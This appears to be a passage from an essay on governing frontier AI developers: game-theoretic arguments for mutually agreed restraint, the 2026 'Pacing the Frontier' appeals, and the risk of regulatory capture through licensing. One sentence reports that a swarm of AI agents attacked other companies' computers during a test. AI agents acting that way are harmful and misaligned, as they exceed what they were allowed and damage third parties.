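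Regulation reduces domination when it gives the people affected some control over the decision. A law could require Anthropic to publish its criteria for access to Mythos, give reasons for a refusal and let applicants appeal to an independent body. Requiring developers to report accidents also helps, because people cannot challenge risky decisions they never hear about. Published release tests would stop a developer from deciding alone how much risk strangers must accept, without giving officials arbitrary power over the decision.

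The federal review did much less for the public. Under Executive Order 14409, developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, so a hospital that wants early access may now have to satisfy both. There is still no published standard or appeal. Officials may well be more careful about public safety than a company that wants to sell its model. But if they approved a dangerous model because its developer had been helpful in other ways, the public would have no way to find out.

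The accord leaves most of the power with the companies. Outside auditors would check each company's safety controls but report to a committee of that company's board. The companies can abandon the accord without breaking any law, and neither users nor other people at risk can force them to comply.

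## When developers ask to be regulated: mutual restraint or protection from rivals

Some of the leaders who signed the White House accord also spent the autumn of 2026 asking for binding rules. People can have good reason to ask for a threat against themselves, as long as it also applies to everyone else.

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in 1973 with ice hockey. A player had told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he went without one because the other players did. Such a player might gladly vote for a rule requiring everyone to wear a helmet and still need a referee to make him obey it.

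### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model. Each can wait, testing and securing that model before training a stronger one, or race ahead. The table shows how good each outcome is for each developer.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

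A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait would not help, because each company would do better by breaking it.

Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 for racing. A company that races alone gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would get if both waited. If both race, each gets 2 − 2 = 0, which is less than the 1 it would get by waiting while the other raced. Waiting is each company's best choice whatever the other does, so both wait and get 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

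Under Nozick's 1969 conditions, this law coerces both companies even if both lobbied for it. A would race if the penalty applied only to B, so A holds back because of its own penalty. On Wertheimer's theory, the law probably coerces neither, since a company that asked for the law can hardly complain that it violates a right to race. But that consent may not last, since A's next chief executive might want to race and could say that her predecessor had no authority to give up the company's freedom permanently.

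The ecologist Garrett Hardin called such arrangements "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He proposed them in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) as the remedy for problems like that of herdsmen who each gain by adding one more animal to a shared pasture, until they ruin it. He compared them to taxes, which people grumble about but accept because voluntary taxes "would favor the conscienceless". A voluntary slowdown in AI would likewise reward whichever developer had the fewest scruples. But Hardin required agreement only "by the majority of the people affected", not by everyone. He also used the argument against the freedom to have as many children as one likes, which suggests how much a majority could impose on a minority under his formula.

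The case for a penalty also depends on how much a company would gain by racing alone. If that were worth only 2.5, perhaps because a catastrophe would ruin the racer too, each company would wait as long as it was sure that the other would. Inspectors who could confirm that both were waiting would then be enough, without a penalty. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many communities had looked after shared pastures and fisheries for generations by watching one another and imposing small fines of their own. Anyone who wants the state to threaten developers has to believe that they would still be tempted to race under good inspection.

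### What the developers asked for

In the first large joint appeal of 2026, workers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", was published on July 28. It had more than 1,200 signatures in an early count (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories explained that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". According to Sam Altman, OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (Axios, 2026), so the appeal was not simply a revolt of staff against their employers.

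On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing down now instead of preparing to do so later. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' computers during a test. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, joint limits among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Coordination, he wrote, would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the two-company game, coordination would have both companies wait, so neither would lose ground by waiting alone.

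The answers came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman explained that he did not mean stopping. He said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

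None of these men thereby agreed to any particular law, just as someone who favors higher taxes has not agreed to every tax bill. Altman came closer on November 30, when he and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold, which would be a licensing requirement if a public authority judged the proof.

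### The company that did not ask

We can add a third developer, C, which is behind A and B and gains nothing from waiting. C gets 1 if it waits, whatever the others do. It gets 2 if all three race, and 4 if it races while A and B wait. In that case A and B get only 1 each, because C takes the lead they gave up.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happens** | All three race | A and B wait; C races and pays | All three wait |
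| **A gets** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **B gets** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **C gets** | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The penalty of 2 that suited A and B does not stop C, and it leaves A and B worse off than they were without a law. They need a penalty above 3, which would make C wait and leave it with 1 instead of 2. C never agreed to this, yet it is the reason for the higher penalty and the only company that loses from it.

A and B cannot consent for C, even if they outvote it. If two bakers outvoted a third who wanted to open on Sundays, the third would still not have agreed to close. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from others' restraint under a shared scheme owe the same restraint in return, but C gets no benefit. Nozick would object even if it did. He imagined neighbors who set up a public address system and assign everyone a day to run it, and he denied that a man who had enjoyed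 listening from his window was obliged to take his turn.

A and B could try to buy C's agreement. They gain 1 each from the heavier penalty and C loses 1, so if each paid C 0.6, all three would be better off than in the race. But antitrust law generally forbids companies to pay a rival not to compete, so the government would probably have to arrange the payments.

Meta has been the closest to C. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to join the September call and said that each company should make sure its own technology was safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that he expected competition to push companies toward safety. A month later, Meta's newest models had reached the frontier. Forlini (2026) concluded in *Meta’s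 Muse models reach the AI frontier* that this ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown, because one company that refuses can undo it. Some Meta employees had signed the July statement, but they did not speak for the company.

If racing puts strangers in serious danger, C's complaint is much weaker, because C had no right to endanger them. But then the strangers' safety justifies the law, and A and B's request is only some further evidence that the danger is real.

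The game cannot show that a rule is good for the public, because a price-fixing cartel can have the same payoffs. Two airlines might get 3 each if both keep fares high and 2 each if both cut them. If only one cuts fares, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A penalty for cutting fares would help both airlines at their passengers' expense. Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that antitrust plaintiffs have already sued four of Meta's rivals on grounds that match Zuckerberg's reasons for staying out. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

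### Keeping rivals out and going easy on insiders

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A few companies that each stand to gain millions will lobby harder than millions of customers who each stand to lose a few dollars. One of the main things an industry can get from the state is control over the entry of new rivals. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a new major carrier to start since it was created in 1938.

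A license can protect established companies even if it costs them money, as long as it burdens their rivals more. Suppose getting a license costs $20 million per model. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so one license would take about 0.03 percent of it. A startup with $100 million in annual revenue would lose 20 percent of that revenue. Law & Liberty adds that investors would hesitate to back a startup that might never get its license.

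David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of protection since at least October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI and wrote that the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). In March 2026 he conceded that its motives might be ideological, but said the rules it wanted would still create "moats" against newcomers (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). The later argument is better because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

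Sacks repeated the charge against Amodei's November plan, saying that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He is right about fixed costs, but his objection about custom models depends on whom a law would cover. The tests that Amodei proposed in June applied only above a compute threshold that few such models would reach. The fixed costs would be hardest on a challenger just above that threshold.

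Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, has nearly the opposite worry. He wants more regulation than Sacks does and believes that Amodei means what he says. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), he argues that AI companies should not design their own restraint, because they will propose rules that suit them and revise them when they get in the way. He asks who would pay the evaluators stationed at Anthropic. He says they would depend on the company if it paid them well, but would soon apply for engineering jobs if they earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them did. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

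Karpf fears that inspectors will go easy on insiders, which can happen even where rules keep no one out of the market. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling. Its staff accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from oil companies, and rubber-stamped inspection reports. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the Obama administration abolished the agency.

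Karpf is partly unfair to Amodei, who had asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer and has since outlined legislation. But requiring evaluators by law would not settle who chooses and pays them. American bank supervision offers a partial answer, because banks fund much of it through compulsory fees but do not pick the examiners or set their salaries.

Sincere people can also help bring about rules that protect established companies. Economists call this "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists made the moral case for the bans, which sent customers to bootleggers. The R Street Institute applies the idea to AI regulation and warns that the result can be the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rules directly. In AI, sincere advocates of regulation and people who want it for commercial advantage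 may work for the same company.

### What licenses did to wages, entry and quality

Economists have studied licensing most closely in ordinary occupations. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) analyzed a survey of about 2,500 American workers and found that 29 percent needed a government license for their job. Those workers earned about 18 percent more than unlicensed workers with similar education and experience. Some or all of that gap may exist because licensed workers were better at their jobs in ways the survey missed.

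Later studies compared states to better isolate the effects of licensing. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared neighboring areas across state borders where only one of the two states licensed an occupation. Licensing reduced the number of people in the occupation by 17 to 27 percent on average. Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) compared occupations across all the states and estimated that licensing an occupation raised wages by 15 percent and cut employment by 29 percent. Customers seemed to value licensed work more, which offset about 80 percent of the price increase. Even so, workers and customers together lost about 12 percent of the value they would otherwise have got from the occupation.

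The evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied a website where Americans hire people for home improvements. In states with stricter licensing, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the site again. But D. Mark Anderson and three other economists found that when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, the death rate among mothers fell by roughly 7 percent. Licensing seems more likely to help when mistakes kill people and customers cannot judge quality for themselves, which is the situation supporters of AI licensing describe.

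The figures on wages and entry do not apply directly to a handful of very large companies. A license can easily deter a hairdresser who would have to spend a year's savings on training, but a company that has to spend $5 billion on chips will not be deterred by a license that adds $50 million, or 1 percent. A frontier license would be more likely to keep out newcomers by delaying or refusing their applications. The studies of home improvement and midwives also measured effects on customers, whereas an AI license is mainly meant to protect third parties.

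Stephen Ryan (2012) studied the American cement industry, which is concentrated and has expensive plants, after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. He found that the new rules raised the cost of entry so much that buyers and producers together lost at least $810 million, not counting the benefits of cleaner air. Established producers still gained because fewer rivals entered, although an ordinary estimate of compliance costs would have shown them losing. This supports Sacks's argument that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money.

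Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found a result less favorable to the leaders in high-risk medical devices, where the first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited about seven months (34 percent) longer than the companies that followed it. The wait was much shorter where regulators had published objective guidelines. Frontier developers would probably also have to wait while officials learned to test each new kind of model, and their followers would benefit. But small companies were less likely than large ones to go first with a new device, perhaps because they could not afford the wait.

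Who sits on the licensing board also matters. In North Carolina, practicing dentists held six of the eight seats on the board that regulated dentistry, and the board ordered beauty salons to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board could face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervised it. A licensing board made up of frontier developers would deserve at least as much suspicion.

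### Thresholds, evaluators and mixed motives

Anthropic mainly answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that its proposals spare smaller companies. In an August post reproduced by The Code/X Archive, Amodei wrote that he tries to slow down frontier developers "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He cited the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53, lighter tests for models behind the frontier, and a version of pacing that would slow only the very best models. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had also argued that simple thresholds would protect startups, according to The Decoder.

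A rule that slowed only the leading developers would do little to protect them, because everyone else could catch up. A freeze on all large training runs, however, would preserve their lead. Thresholds therefore answer the charge of regulatory capture only if they exempt the companies that are catching up. Thresholds also leave out small models that anyone can download and modify. These models worry safety advocates, but every extension of the rules to cover them would strengthen Sacks's case.

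Independent evaluators also help. If Anthropic neither chose nor paid the people who decided whether a model passed, it could not easily bias the test toward its own products. Its staff would still know the most about how such tests work, so officials would also need advice from other developers and from outsiders.

A self-interested proposal can still be right. DuPont, then the largest producer of ozone-damaging chemicals, supported international limits on them in 1986, when it had reason to expect to profit from substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was a good treaty anyway. Kahn (2026) makes a similar point about restaurants in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. Opening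 a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model, so the comparison is weak evidence about how many AI developers would survive regulation.

### Telling capture from restraint

In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But in the two-company game, a developer that sincerely wants everyone to wait still does better by racing when its rival races, so we can't infer its motives from its refusal to stop unilaterally.

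A smaller sacrifice is more informative because a developer can make it without dropping out of the race. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. Altman put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. This is weak evidence, since a company might accept a six-week delay to win years of protection, or might have other reasons to postpone a share sale. Companies may also have asked for moderate rules in September because they feared harsher ones, such as the ban Senator Sanders was proposing.

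Offering developers a choice between two rules that protect the public equally well but treat rivals differently would reveal more about their motives. Congress could fund safety tests with a flat fee per model or with a levy proportional to revenue. A company that wanted protection from rivals would prefer the flat fee, while one that mainly wanted the tests should accept the levy. When a proposal serves both aims, a developer's support for it doesn't show which aim the developer has. For example, Anthropic wants a crackdown on the large-scale copying of models through their answers, which would make it harder both for hostile states to get dangerous abilities and for competitors to catch up.

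Legislators could also compare what companies say in public with the amendments they request in private. If a developer praised a threshold in an essay and then lobbied to lower it as a rival approached, that would show it wanted protection from competition.

Once a licensing law was in force, the agency's records would be the best evidence. Signs of capture would include newcomers waiting longer than established developers for the same test, officials excusing a leader's failed test, and inspectors regularly leaving for jobs at the companies they had inspected. With only five or ten developers, nobody could repeat Blair and Chung's comparison of thousands of workers, and a single new entrant could change the result. Outsiders would instead have to read the individual decisions, which they could do only if the law required the agency to publish its reasons.
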